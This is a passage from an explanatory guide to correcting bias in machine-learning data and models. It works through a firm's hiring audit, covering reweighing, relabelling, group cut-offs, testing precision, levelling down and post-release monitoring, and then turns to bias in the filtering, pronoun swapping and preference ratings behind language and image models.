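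The method also has practical limits. It repairs one feature at a time, so combinations of features can still reveal a person's sex. After the repair, men and women might have the same distributions of age and of experience, but a 45-year-old with little experience might still usually be a woman. The method doesn't work for features without a natural order, such as the name of a university. The firm would have to know each new applicant's sex to look up their rank. The 1991 US law on employment tests would probably forbid adjusting test scores in this way.

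Learned fair representations go further and replace the whole file with new numbers. In the version published by Richard Zemel and colleagues in 2013, a program creates a small set of typical profiles and describes each applicant as a mixture of them, such as 70% of profile 2 and 30% of profile 5. It adjusts the profiles to meet three goals: the mixtures should predict the labels well, keep as much of the original information as possible, and use each profile equally often for men and women. The user decides how much each goal counts. If the labels are biased, the first goal still pulls the profiles towards the recruiters' preferences. The numbers are also hard to explain, so applicants cannot dispute them, even though the firm promised to correct mistakes that applicants point out.

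### Newer ways to choose the weights

Reweighing gives all the women marked suitable the same weight, although some files may do more than others to make a model unfair. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for these files using influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one file were missing, without retraining it. The method estimates how removing each file would change the model's errors on men and on women. The simpler version gives the same lower weight to all files whose removal would reduce errors on women and increase errors on men, then retrains the model. A second version gives each file its own weight. Both versions limit how much performance the model may lose.

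This would be a poor choice for the firm because the method counts a mismatch with the recorded label as an error. In reading B, a file that trains the model to reject suitable women reduces the recorded errors on women, so there is no basis for lowering its weight. Yang and colleagues also use "equality of opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates, whereas Hardt and colleagues defined it by true positive rates, so readers should check which definition a result uses.

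Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, find weights by trial and error. They start with 20 sets of random weights between 0 and 2, each set containing one weight for every combination of group and label. They train a model with each set and score it for accuracy and fairness. Sets that no other set beats on both scores are the most likely to be kept, and the program combines and randomly alters the kept sets to make new ones. After 50 rounds it has tried 1,000 sets, and the user can choose among those with the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

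These weights gave better compromises between accuracy and demographic parity than both the standard formula and equal weights on 10 of 11 datasets. When the fairness goal concerned false negatives instead, they did so on only 2. Saini and colleagues suspect that demographic parity is easier to improve because a model can achieve it by giving every group fewer favourable decisions. The search optimises both scores against the recorded labels, so it can't detect errors in them.

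Reweighing needs a different calculation when the label is a quantity, such as a salary or a rating out of 100, because an exact value may occur only once in the data. *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) replaces the shares in the formula with densities, which measure how common nearby values are. Suppose 40% of applicants are women, 2% of applicants have a rating within a point of 80, and 0.5% of all applicants are women with such a rating. These women get a weight of 0.4 × 0.02 / 0.005 = 1.6.

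Xi and Yu prove that a model trained with these weights satisfies equalised odds, or its equivalent for quantities, on its training data. The proof requires that men and women with the same label have otherwise similar files. Ionescu and colleagues describe reweighing as implicitly enforcing demographic parity. Equal weighted labels do push a model towards equal pass rates, but the example with strong and weak CVs shows that they don't guarantee them. In reading A, reweighing gives applicants of both sexes a score of 0.73 for a strong CV and 0.14 for a weak one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model satisfies equalised odds, passing 80% of suitable and 20% of unsuitable applicants of each sex, but not demographic parity, because it passes 50% of all men and only 35% of all women.

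### Correcting the model or its decisions instead

In-processing builds fairness into the learning procedure itself. Instead of minimising errors alone, the procedure might minimise

errors + *k* × gap between the groups

where the gap could be the difference in true positive rates and *k* sets how much it matters. In another version, called adversarial debiasing, a second model tries to guess each person's sex from the first model's predictions, and the first model loses points when the guess succeeds. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, examined 204 open-source projects that used fairness software and found that in-processing was the most common kind of correction.

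In-processing can handle some label errors. *Recovering from Biased Data* proves that training on biased labels can still produce the best possible yes-or-no model if the model has to satisfy equal opportunity. The result holds even in the case above, where label bias and missing applicants hide each other. The proof assumes that equal shares of men and women are suitable, that the recruiters' errors are unrelated to anything else in the files, that the disadvantaged group is not too large, and that the outcome is not too hard to predict.

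Reading B with strong and weak CVs meets these conditions. Without a constraint, the model passes men with strong CVs and rejects all the women. The constraint requires it to pass the same share of the women marked suitable as of the men. The model can do this with the fewest errors by passing everyone with a strong CV, which includes 80% of the applicants of each sex who were marked suitable.

| Model | Mistakes according to the recruiters' marks | Real mistakes |
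|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 220 | 320 |
| Equal opportunity required | 260 | 200 |

The better model again looks worse to anyone who checks it against the marks.

In-processing is difficult mainly because a pass rate jumps whenever an applicant crosses the cut-off, so most learning procedures can't adjust to it directly and need a smooth approximation. Jiang and Nachum report that this can make training unstable. The firm also needs access to the training code, which a company that buys its model seldom has.

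Post-processing changes a model's decisions without changing the model, usually by setting a separate cut-off for each group. In reading B, women's uncorrected scores are half what they should be, so a cut-off of one-twelfth for women has the same effect as one-sixth for men. This is cheap and works on a model that the firm has bought. Kamiran and Calders treat group cut-offs as a theoretical upper limit on how well their own methods could do, because the cut-offs use information about sex that the other methods give up. They reject group cut-offs in practice because it is contradictory to base decisions on sex in order to make them independent of it. Employers in the EU and the United States also face the legal objections to separate cut-offs.

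Pre-processing is more flexible than in-processing, because the corrected data work with almost any learning procedure, and it carries less legal risk than group cut-offs. But the firm controls only what the model learns from, and correcting that may not improve the predictions. The firm should probably pay for the remaining 160 hours of relabelling if it can. Otherwise, it should train with an equal opportunity constraint or triple the weight of the women's favourable marks, and keep the assessors' 200 relabelled files for testing.

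### Matching the method to the fault

| What the audit found | What to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A group is too small, but its labels are sound | Collect more files, or weight the group up to its share of the population | A few unusual people dominate the group |
| Recruiters wrongly turned down members of one group, and the firm can afford new labels | Relabel the files by hand | The assessors share the recruiters' prejudices |
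| The same, but the firm can relabel only a sample | Give the group's favourable marks more weight, or train with an equal opportunity constraint | The groups' true rates differ, or the errors follow a pattern, such as career gaps |
| Rates differ and nobody knows why | Relabel a sample before correcting anything | An automatic correction adds errors to sound labels |
| Some recruiters are stricter than others | Reweigh by recruiter | The recruiters saw different kinds of applicants |
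| A relevant feature undercounts one group's ability | Measure the ability better, or use the disparate impact remover | The repair erases a real difference, and needs each new applicant's sex |
| A proxy has no bearing on the job | Remove it | Other features reveal the same information |
| The firm bought the model and can't retrain it | Ask the vendor for a correction, or take legal advice on group cut-offs | Separate cut-offs may be unlawful |

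## Testing whether the correction helped and whom it harmed

A correction can narrow the gap between men and women by helping the women, by hurting the men, or both. To find out which, the firm has to run the model with and without the correction on the same applicants and count each group's errors separately. It also needs labels it trusts, because a test against the recruiters' marks would favour whichever model copies the recruiters best.

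### Setting up the test

The firm has kept the assessors' 200 relabelled files for testing. If it also needs trusted labels to choose a correction or a cut-off, it should set some of these files aside for that, since the correction that scores best out of ten on the test files probably does so partly by luck.

The 200 files aren't a cross-section of the applicants. The firm drew 50 women from the 100 whom recruiters had marked suitable and 50 from the 300 they had rejected, so each file from the first group represents two women and each from the second represents six. Suppose the model passes 45 of the 50 women marked suitable, and 7 of the 17 suitable women whom the assessors found among the rejected. A simple count gives 52 of 67, or 78%. The correct estimate weights each file by the number of women it represents, giving (45 × 2 + 7 × 6) / (50 × 2 + 17 × 6), or 65%.

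The firm must also test with the cut-off it will use. The next table applies two cut-offs to the scores from the earlier example with strong and weak CVs, under reading B, in which half of the applicants of each sex are suitable. "Miss rate" is another name for the false negative rate.

| | Uncorrected, cut-off 1/2 | Reweighed, cut-off 1/2 | Uncorrected, cut-off 1/6 | Reweighed, cut-off 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
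| Suitable men missed | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Suitable women missed | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Unsuitable men interviewed | 20% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Unsuitable women interviewed | 0% | 20% | 20% | 100% |

With a cut-off of one-half, reweighing is a complete success. With the firm's own cut-off of one-sixth, the miss rates differ by 20 points both before and after reweighing, but the people missed are now men. The firm counts a wrongful rejection as equal to five wasted interviews, and by that measure the total harm rises slightly, from 540 to 560. A report that gave only the size of the gap would show neither change.

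Results for men and women can also hide what happens to smaller groups. Suppose that 150 of the 200 suitable women have unbroken careers and 50 have career gaps, and that a correction raises the share of suitable women who pass from 80% to 85%. The number who pass could have risen from 120 to 141 among those with unbroken careers but fallen from 40 to 29 among those with career gaps, which would cut the second group's pass rate from 80% to 58%.

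### How precise the results are

A small test group gives an uncertain result. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For a miss rate, it extends in each direction by roughly

1.96 × √(miss rate × (1 − miss rate) / number of suitable people tested)

With 25 suitable people and a miss rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 36%. With 400 people, the margin is about 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. For very small groups, such as the ten suitable women with foreign degrees, the formula becomes unreliable, and the firm should report the counts and read the individual files.

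The margin of error for a gap is wider than for a single rate because both groups' rates are uncertain. The firm's limit is a five-point difference between men's and women's true positive rates. Even if both rates were 80%, the firm would need about 490 suitable people of each sex to get a five-point margin on the gap. In reading B, its 1,000 files contain only 300 suitable men and 200 suitable women, so one year's applicants can't confirm that the model meets the limit. The firm can add later rounds to the test as it relabels them, and treat the limit as provisionally met until it has enough files.

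Comparing two models on the same people is more precise than testing each on different people. Suppose that, among 200 suitable women, the corrected model passes 20 whom the original rejected and rejects 4 whom the original passed, a net gain of 16 women, or eight percentage points. Only the 24 changed decisions affect the comparison, and the margin of error is about five points. If the firm had tested each model on a different 200 women, the margin would be about eight points, and the gain could easily be chance.

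### When the gap shrinks because a minority does worse

Ionescu and colleagues used simulated patients to find out whom reweighing harms. Each dataset described 10,000 people by their group and three other traits, all of which affected their probability of having an illness. The other traits didn't differ between the groups, and the labels were accurate by construction. The illness rate was 10% in group B and about 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A, which made up either a fifth or half of the population. The researchers simulated each of the six combinations 3,000 times. Each time, they trained models on 7,000 people, with and without reweighing, and tested them on the other 3,000 with a cut-off of 0.5.

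In the average results for logistic regression, a standard method of estimating probabilities, reweighing did the most harm when group A was a minority with the higher rate of illness.

| | Without reweighing | With reweighing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority's miss rate | 30.7% | 36.8% | +6.1 points |
| Majority's miss rate | 41.0% | 38.9% | −2.1 points |
| Gap | 10.3 points | 2.1 points | −8.2 points |

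About three-quarters of the improvement in the gap came from missing more sick people in the minority, an extra 82 for every 10,000 of its members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points because fewer missed cases in the majority offset the extra ones in the minority. In a population of 10,000, with about 270 sick people in the minority and 800 in the majority, reweighing misses about 16 more of the 270 and 17 fewer of the 800. The minority also had about 72 fewer false alarms per 10,000 members, which partly compensates, though a needless follow-up appointment is usually less harmful than an untreated illness.

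The minority bears most of the harm because reweighing pulls each group's predictions towards the overall rate of illness. In this example that rate is 10.7%, close to the majority's 10% but well below the minority's 13.5%, so the minority's predicted odds fall by about 23%. A minority member with a 55% chance of being ill gets a score of about 49%, just under the cut-off.

The results were much better when the minority had the lower rate of illness. Its miss rate fell by 11.2 points while the majority's rose by 2.0, so only 15% of the reduction in the gap came from harm to the majority. When the minority had the higher rate of illness, its miss rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points, depending on which of six types of model was used. In one of these, a decision tree, reweighing turned a gap of 0.3 points into one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

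Ionescu and colleagues deliberately used accurate labels, so their simulation matches the firm's reading A and can't be used to estimate the harm where a group's cases are underrecorded. The models were also given each person's group, which an employer would usually withhold.

### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise the common practice of defining fairness as a small gap between groups. An organisation can close a gap by "levelling down", which they define narrowly as making some people worse off when this isn't necessary to benefit anyone else. Cancer screening is one of their examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. If the hospital makes the program less sensitive for the first group until it finds only 70% of their cancers, the gap disappears.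 For every 1,000 people with cancer in that group, 200 more go undetected, and no patient in the other group is better off.

The simulation by Ionescu and colleagues is a less obvious case because the majority did gain, but that gain didn't require the minority's loss. Lowering the cut-off for the majority alone would have found more of its sick members, with more false alarms, and left the minority's results unchanged.

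Some losses are easier to defend. If the firm has only 400 interview slots, every extra woman it interviews displaces a man. This redistributes interviews, so the argument against levelling down doesn't apply. A loss may also remove an advantage that people should never have had, as when recruiters have been approving unsuitable men.

A more ambitious defence is that the wrong lies in the injustice that produced the gap. On this view, if the hospital's program works badly for one group because nobody bothered to collect its data, using the program anyway treats that group's lives as less important, and avoiding that wrong can be worth a loss even if nobody gains. A more practical argument is that a developer who can't release a program until it works for everyone has a reason to fix it. Both arguments have some force when the loss is small or temporary, but they are hard to accept when the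 loss is 200 undetected cancers and the hospital has no plan for improving the program. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that anyone who levels down should have to justify it, and that researchers seldom measure or report what a justification would need.

Their alternative is a minimum rate for every group, such as finding at least 85% of cancers in each. A hospital can't meet this by making the program worse for the group with 70%. But *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a rule worded to require an equal share of each group to reach some minimum can still level down, since lowering the share in all groups may satisfy it. A fixed minimum also permits a fall from 90% to 85% in the better-served group. The firm should therefore set a minimum and also require a written reason for any group whose miss rate goes up.

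### Which corrections do best in large comparisons

Comparisons of correction methods are easy to get wrong. Suppose one team reports 82% accuracy with a three-point gap and another reports 80% with no gap. The first team's method may be better, or it may have started from a better model, or the extra accuracy may come from tolerating the three points. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, designed a comparison that separates these explanations. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from American census surveys, and in each test paired four standard types of model with five methods that correct the data or the training. Their measure of unfairness was the largest gap in true or false positive rates between racial groups. The procedure was as follows:

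1. Take each trained model, including the corrected ones, and find the group cut-offs that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. They call this "unprocessing".
2. Pick the model that is now the most accurate.
3. For each size of gap that one might tolerate, find the group cut-offs that keep this model within it at the least cost in accuracy.
4. Compare the results with all the original models, on people whom neither the training nor the choice of cut-offs had used.

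The single model with adjusted cut-offs matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller comparison on the Adult income data, where decision rules applied to an ordinary model's scores clearly beat an in-processing method.

The other methods can still be useful because they sometimes produce better scores. On three of the five main census datasets, training with a fairness method produced the most accurate underlying model. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing time may be one reason, since one of the in-processing methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. Exact equality can require the program to decide some people's cases partly at random. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of five points removed the need for this.

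The study covers only tabular data and only equal error rates, and it assumes that the recorded labels are correct. It also assumes that an organisation may use a different cut-off for each group, which employers in the EU and the United States probably can't do. The firm can best use group cut-offs as a benchmark in testing. If reweighing lowers accuracy by five points, and group cut-offs would lower it by one while leaving the same gap between groups, then four of the five points come from the firm's choice of method.

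Cruz and Hardt left out the COMPAS and German Credit datasets because of errors in their collection or coding. The German data describe 1,000 people from the 1970s, and nobody can reliably determine their sex. Many studies of fairness methods, including the label-flipping experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, still rely on both datasets, and their results on these two deserve less weight.

Results from medical data are more mixed. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) studied 366,825 courses of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction. Their models predicted which patients would drop out, so that clinics could offer them reminders, counselling or transport. A false positive is a patient the model wrongly flags as likely to drop out. The table shows the gap in false positive rates between Black and White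 patients, in percentage points.

| Type of model | No correction | Reweighing | In-processing | Group cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gradient boosting | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | Not tested | 19.9 |

Group cut-offs worked best except with the neural network. Wang and colleagues think the network was an exception because its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so moving a cut-off changes few decisions. The gaps often shrank because false positives rose among White patients, and in some cases the false positive rate rose for both groups. The researchers also checked combinations of race with age and ethnicity, and found that the corrections generally reduced the average false positive rate and the differences between these smaller groups.

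The uncorrected models had also correctly flagged a share 22 to 25 points larger of the Black patients who did drop out. If a clinic closes that gap by flagging fewer Black patients, some who need help will no longer be offered it. Equal rates may therefore be the wrong aim, and a clinic should first ask what happens to patients after the model flags them.

Another test examines "recourse", meaning the changes that would lead a model to accept someone it has refused, such as paying off part of a debt. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, compared reweighing, uniform sampling and preferential sampling on five datasets about credit and income. For each refused person, a program searched for a small set of changes that would reverse the decision. The researchers then compared the size of these changes between groups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

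Without a correction, members of the disadvantaged group had to change 0.0076 more on average than other people to be accepted. Reweighing raised this gap to 0.0121 and uniform sampling to 0.0125, although both made acceptance rates more equal on several datasets. The increase is small, like having to move one feature in a 20-feature file by a further 9% of its range. One dataset had only 14 refused people in the disadvantaged group.

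Cavus and Yardimci recommend preferential sampling, which lowered some measures of the extra burden, though only the differences in the size of the changes were statistically significant. The method overcorrected badly on the Adult income data. The models recognised high-earning women about 0.92 times as often as high-earning men before the correction, and 1.6 to 1.8 times as often afterwards. The firm promised applicants a chance to explain and correct their files, so it should also test recourse, for example by checking whether the same explanation of a career gap changes the result as often for women as for men.

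### Why accuracy can seem to fall

A correction often lowers a model's measured accuracy, which managers may see as a necessary trade-off for fairness. Ionescu and colleagues note that this need not be a problem when the recorded labels reflect past discrimination. In reading B, for example, the equal opportunity constraint from the previous section lowers the model's accuracy against the recruiters' marks by four points but raises its real accuracy by twelve. In reading A, where the marks are right, a fall in accuracy would be a real loss, and the firm shouldn't dismiss it by blaming the labels.

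The quickest way to tell whether the recruiters' marks are right is to assess only the applicants on whom the two models disagree. Here these are the 200 women with strong CVs, whom the constrained model passes and the other rejects. In a random sample of 50 of them, about 20 will be suitable if the marks are right, and about 40 if recruiters turned down half of the suitable women. Two assessors could read the 50 files in ten hours between them, and chance would hardly ever make one result look like the other.

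### Watching the model after release

A test covers only the applicants in it, and later applicants may differ. If a large local employer closes, for example, many good applicants will suddenly have career gaps, and a model that learned to mark down applicants for gaps will miss more of them. Wang and colleagues repeated their study on treatment records from 2020 to 2023, after the pandemic had changed how clinics worked, and found similar differences between groups. That suggests the problem persists, but they reran the whole procedure on the new records, so the result doesn't show how well a model from 2019 would have worked in 2023.

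In every round, the firm can compare figures that need no new labels, such as each group's share of applicants, its pass rate and how often its fields are blank. These can show that something has changed, but not whether the model is missing suitable people. To find that out, the firm needs the 100 randomly chosen rejected files it has already agreed to read each round. If 10 of the 100 are suitable, the model has probably missed about 48 of the 480 people in that pool, though the true number could be from about 20 to 75. Combining four rounds would halve the margin of error if neither the applicants nor the model had changed much.

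A model can also corrupt the data used to train the next model, which is called a feedback loop. Suppose that in reading B the firm uses the uncorrected model with its one-sixth cut-off. The model passes all the men and the 200 women with strong CVs, and rejects the 200 women with weak CVs because they score only 0.10. Interviewers judge everyone they meet correctly. The firm then records the women it never met as "unsuitable" and trains the next model on this round's data.

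| Applicants | Truly suitable | Old training data | New training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, strong CV | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Men, weak CV | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Women, strong CV | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Women, weak CV | 20% | 10% | 0% |

Interviews have corrected the records of women with strong CVs, raising women's overall recorded suitability rate from 25% to 40% and making the data look fairer. But 40 suitable women with weak CVs are wrongly labelled unsuitable, and the next model will learn that such women are never suitable. It will reject them again, so no interview will reveal the mistake.

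The firm can break the loop by leaving the label blank for applicants no one has assessed, and by having people assess a random sample of those the model rejects. If they read 50 of the 200 files, they should find about 10 suitable women. Each of the 50 files then counts four times in training, and the estimate for this group returns to about 20%, give or take 11 points. Applicants also respond to the model. If women with career gaps hear that the firm never interviews people like them and stop applying, the miss rate may even improve, so the firm should keep comparing its applicants with the qualified population.

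Finally, the firm should decide in advance what would make it stop using the model. Its rules might look like this.

| What the firm checks | Investigate if | Stop using the model if |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rates of men and women | They differ by more than 5 points | The whole confidence interval for the gap lies above 5 points |
| Miss rate in any group large enough to measure | It is 5 points higher than in the release test | The whole interval lies above the agreed maximum |
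| Pass rates | One sex passes less than 80% as often as the other | Assessors find that the model is rejecting suitable people because of a proxy |
| Who applies, and for what | A group's share changes by 10 points | The job or the form changes and nobody has retested the model |
| Human reading of rejected files | Readers fall behind | The firm can't spare the 22 hours |

The rules use two levels because small samples and repeated checks produce false alarms, and a firm that withdrew its model at every false alarm would soon ignore the rules. But if the firm waits for the whole interval to cross the limit, a small group may be harmed for several rounds before the evidence is strong enough. While it investigates, the firm can have people read all of that group's files.

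The rules should also name a person who can stop the model without asking the manager whose budget benefits from it, and specify what will replace the model. For this firm, the replacement is 100 hours of reading for every 1,000 applicants. The firm should keep rejected files for as long as the law allows, so that if it withdraws the model, someone can reread them and contact the people it should have interviewed.

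## Reducing bias in the data behind language and image models

The firm could audit and correct its 1,000 files because each one records a verdict and the applicant's sex. Suppose it instead pays to use a general-purpose language model to decide from each CV whether to interview the applicant. The developer trained that model on billions of web pages, which contain no verdicts on anyone's suitability and seldom state the writer's sex or ethnicity. The developer also can't know whether a customer will use the model to screen applicants, translate letters or write songs. Reweighing and relabelling need a label and a list of groups, so they don't work on such data. Developers instead decide which pages to keep, which sentences to rewrite and which answers to reward.

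### Where bias enters

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of example answers. Finally, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well.

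| Stage | Data | How a bias could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books | Most pages about engineers say "he" |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers | Sample references praise women for warmth and men for leadership |
| Preference ratings | People's choices between two answers | Raters mark down answers in an unfamiliar dialect |

Customers can rarely inspect any of this. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff, point out that a firm building a hiring tool on someone else's model must itself show that the tool complies with the AI Act. Much of the evidence it needs depends on technical details that only the model's maker has.

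### Filters that remove minority writing

Web text contains abuse, pornography and spam, so developers filter it before pretraining. The best-known warning about this step concerns C4, a collection of 365 million web pages. The Google researchers who assembled it discarded every page containing any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed, including discussions of same-sex marriage.

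Dodge and colleagues also used a program that estimates which group's English a page most resembles, based on its vocabulary. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages closest to African American English and 32% of those closest to Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those closest to White-aligned English.

Vocabulary is weak evidence of who wrote a page, though. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 pages the same program had picked out. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the pages, and the program's most confident guesses were the least accurate. Many of the pages were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to pages with a certain vocabulary, and the rate for writing by Black Americans could be higher or lower.

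Little African American English reaches language models. Deas and colleagues studied 12 text collections, and in all but one, which was limited to educational pages, a program classified between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents as African American English. Readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect probably weren't written by a native speaker. Some were company marketing in imitation slang. Newer filters are mostly trained models instead of word lists, but 13 of the 16 that the team tested were more likely to discard African American English than White mainstream English.

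Gender identity shows a similar pattern. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines sentences that at least one of four filters flagged. Of these, the C4 blocklist flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. A different list, of racist and sexist slurs, flagged the transgender mentions slightly less often than the others. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. That figure probably exaggerates the filters' mistakes, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

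Removing the filters would also do harm. In the study by Deas and colleagues, the blocklist reduced the share of texts that readers found inappropriate or stereotyped, although the readers agreed little on which texts those were. Without filters, the model would also learn from more song lyrics and imitation slang. Better sources, such as transcripts of real conversations, would probably help more, and most of the filters scored such transcripts higher than tweets and lyrics. Dodge and colleagues advise against blocklists and want developers to document the text they discard as well as the text they keep. A data statement could usefully include this information.

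### Swapping "he" and "she"

A developer can also add text instead of deleting it. In counterfactual augmentation, the developer copies each sentence, changes the gendered words in the copy and trains the model on both versions. Suppose 800 sentences about engineers use "he" and 200 use "she". Adding a swapped copy of each gives 1,000 sentences with each pronoun, so the word "engineer" no longer predicts the pronoun.

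A program that swaps words blindly produces errors of several sorts.

| Original | After swapping | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The book was his. | The book was her. | "His" becomes "her" before a noun but "hers" on its own |
| She is pregnant with her second child. | He is pregnant with his second child. | The sentence is now true of very few people |
| Marie Curie shared the prize with her husband. | Marie Curie shared the prize with his husband. | The pronoun no longer fits the person |
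| She was the first woman on the board. | He was the first man on the board. | A record of women's exclusion has become a false record of men's |

A grammar program can fix the first error, but fixing the others requires knowledge of the world. The last one matters most for a model that people will ask about history.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether swapping changes what a model learns in pretraining. They used OLMo 2, a language model whose developer publishes its training text and copies of the model saved at many points in training, so outsiders can repeat part of its training with altered data.

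1. They tested a saved copy on pairs of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", asking whom the pronoun meant. The other sentence in each pair had "he".
2. They picked out the pairs that the model got right with the stereotyped pronoun and wrong with the other.
3. In the stretch of training text just before that copy, they found every document that mentioned the professions concerned and changed the stereotyped pronouns to the opposite sex.
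4. They went back to an earlier copy, trained it on the altered stretch and repeated the test.

The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences shrank in both sizes of model, for male and female professions, compared with models that repeated the same stretch of training with the pronouns unaltered. This is better evidence than a correlation between web pages and a model's answers, because only the pronouns differed. But the researchers changed only a short stretch early in training and measured one narrow skill, so the result doesn't show whether the effect would last to the end of training or affect hiring decisions.

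Fine-tuning a model on swapped text takes less computation than repeating pretraining. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) reports that it reduces bias but often makes the model less fluent, partly because crude swaps don't resemble real writing. Its remedy is to pay more attention to context when generating the swapped versions and to discard those with the highest "semantic entropy", a measure of how uncertain their meaning is. With this filter, the models became less biased and stayed fluent.

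### Balancing, collecting and generating pictures

Image models learn from pictures paired with captions. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures captioned "engineer", 800 of men and 200 of women, and 1,000 captioned "nurse", 200 of men and 800 of women. Men and women appear equally often overall, but a model will still learn to connect engineers with men. To prevent this, the developer has to balance men and women within each caption. For engineers, the developer can give each picture of a woman a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each picture of a man a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, then swap the weights for nurses.

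Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this kind of balancing in 2024 on CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with text. Fine-tuning on balanced data worked well against a general preference for one sex but less well against links between sex and occupation. It tended to make the model better at sorting pictures into categories but sometimes made it worse at finding a picture from a description.

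Balancing the number of pictures can even make a model worse for the group it is meant to help. In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026) studied programs that estimate where a person is looking. Their training set had 118,650 pictures of White people, 64,041 of Asian people and 12,950 of Black people. They copied pictures from the smaller groups until all the groups were equal in size, so each picture of a Black person appeared about nine times.

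| Average error, in degrees | White people | Black people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze, original data | 9.8 | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| CrossGaze, with copies | 10.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| PureGaze, original data | 10.7 | 12.3 | 1.5 |
| PureGaze, with copies | 10.7 | 11.8 | 1.1 |

Testing five models on two test sets, with four pairs of groups and four measures of fairness, gave 160 results to compare. Copying minority pictures improved 68 of them, and giving those pictures more weight in training improved 77. Akgül and colleagues suggest that the problem is the pictures themselves. If pictures of Black people have poor contrast or come from a few badly lit places, copying them makes the model learn the poor lighting more thoroughly.

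Collecting new pictures can fill gaps in a dataset that copying existing ones can't. *Gender Shades* showed how much a balanced set of faces can reveal about bias, but its photographs were of politicians, whose faces are already public. Ordinary people have a stronger claim to be asked for consent. In 2025 Sony AI published a set of 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who agreed to take part and were paid. They described their own ancestry and pronouns, so developers don't have to guess anyone's group from a photograph, and they can withdraw. The set is meant for testing models and is far too small to pretrain one. Collecting billions of pictures this way would be prohibitively expensive, so consented pictures are better used for tests and for small, well-chosen additions to the training data.

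Synthetic pictures are cheap by comparison. A developer can have an image generator draw the same workshop with a man at the bench and then with a woman. In 2024, Phillip Howard and colleagues at Intel Labs created about 171,000 such pictures with captions, varying race, sex and body type across occupations. But the generator learned from the same web data, so it may also change the woman's clothes, age or tools. The developer should generate pictures of men as well as women, because if the added female engineers are all synthetic and the male ones are real, the model may learn to recognise the generator's style instead of learning that women can be engineers.

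### Corrective examples and preference ratings

A small number of good examples can change a language model's answers considerably. In 2021 Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison, then at OpenAI, fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on 80 short texts that answered questions about sensitive subjects, such as injustice and human appearance, the way they wanted the model to answer. Raters found the new answers closer to the intended values, and the method worked better on larger models. The team tested the model and added examples to address its worst answers.

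Preference ratings can increase bias. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. They used fixed rules to translate the questions and answers into African American English and ran the test again. All 17 models picked the better answer less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. All 17 also gave translated text lower scores than the original.

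The second result is less certain. The researchers also tested 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had produced both versions, without rule-based translation. On these pairs, only six models gave higher scores to mainstream English, while nine gave clearly higher scores to the African American version. Rule-based translation can sound stilted, and the reward models may have given the translated texts lower scores for that reason. The test with human writing is also limited, because reward models normally score answers to questions, and these texts came without questions.

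### What current models do with a name on a CV

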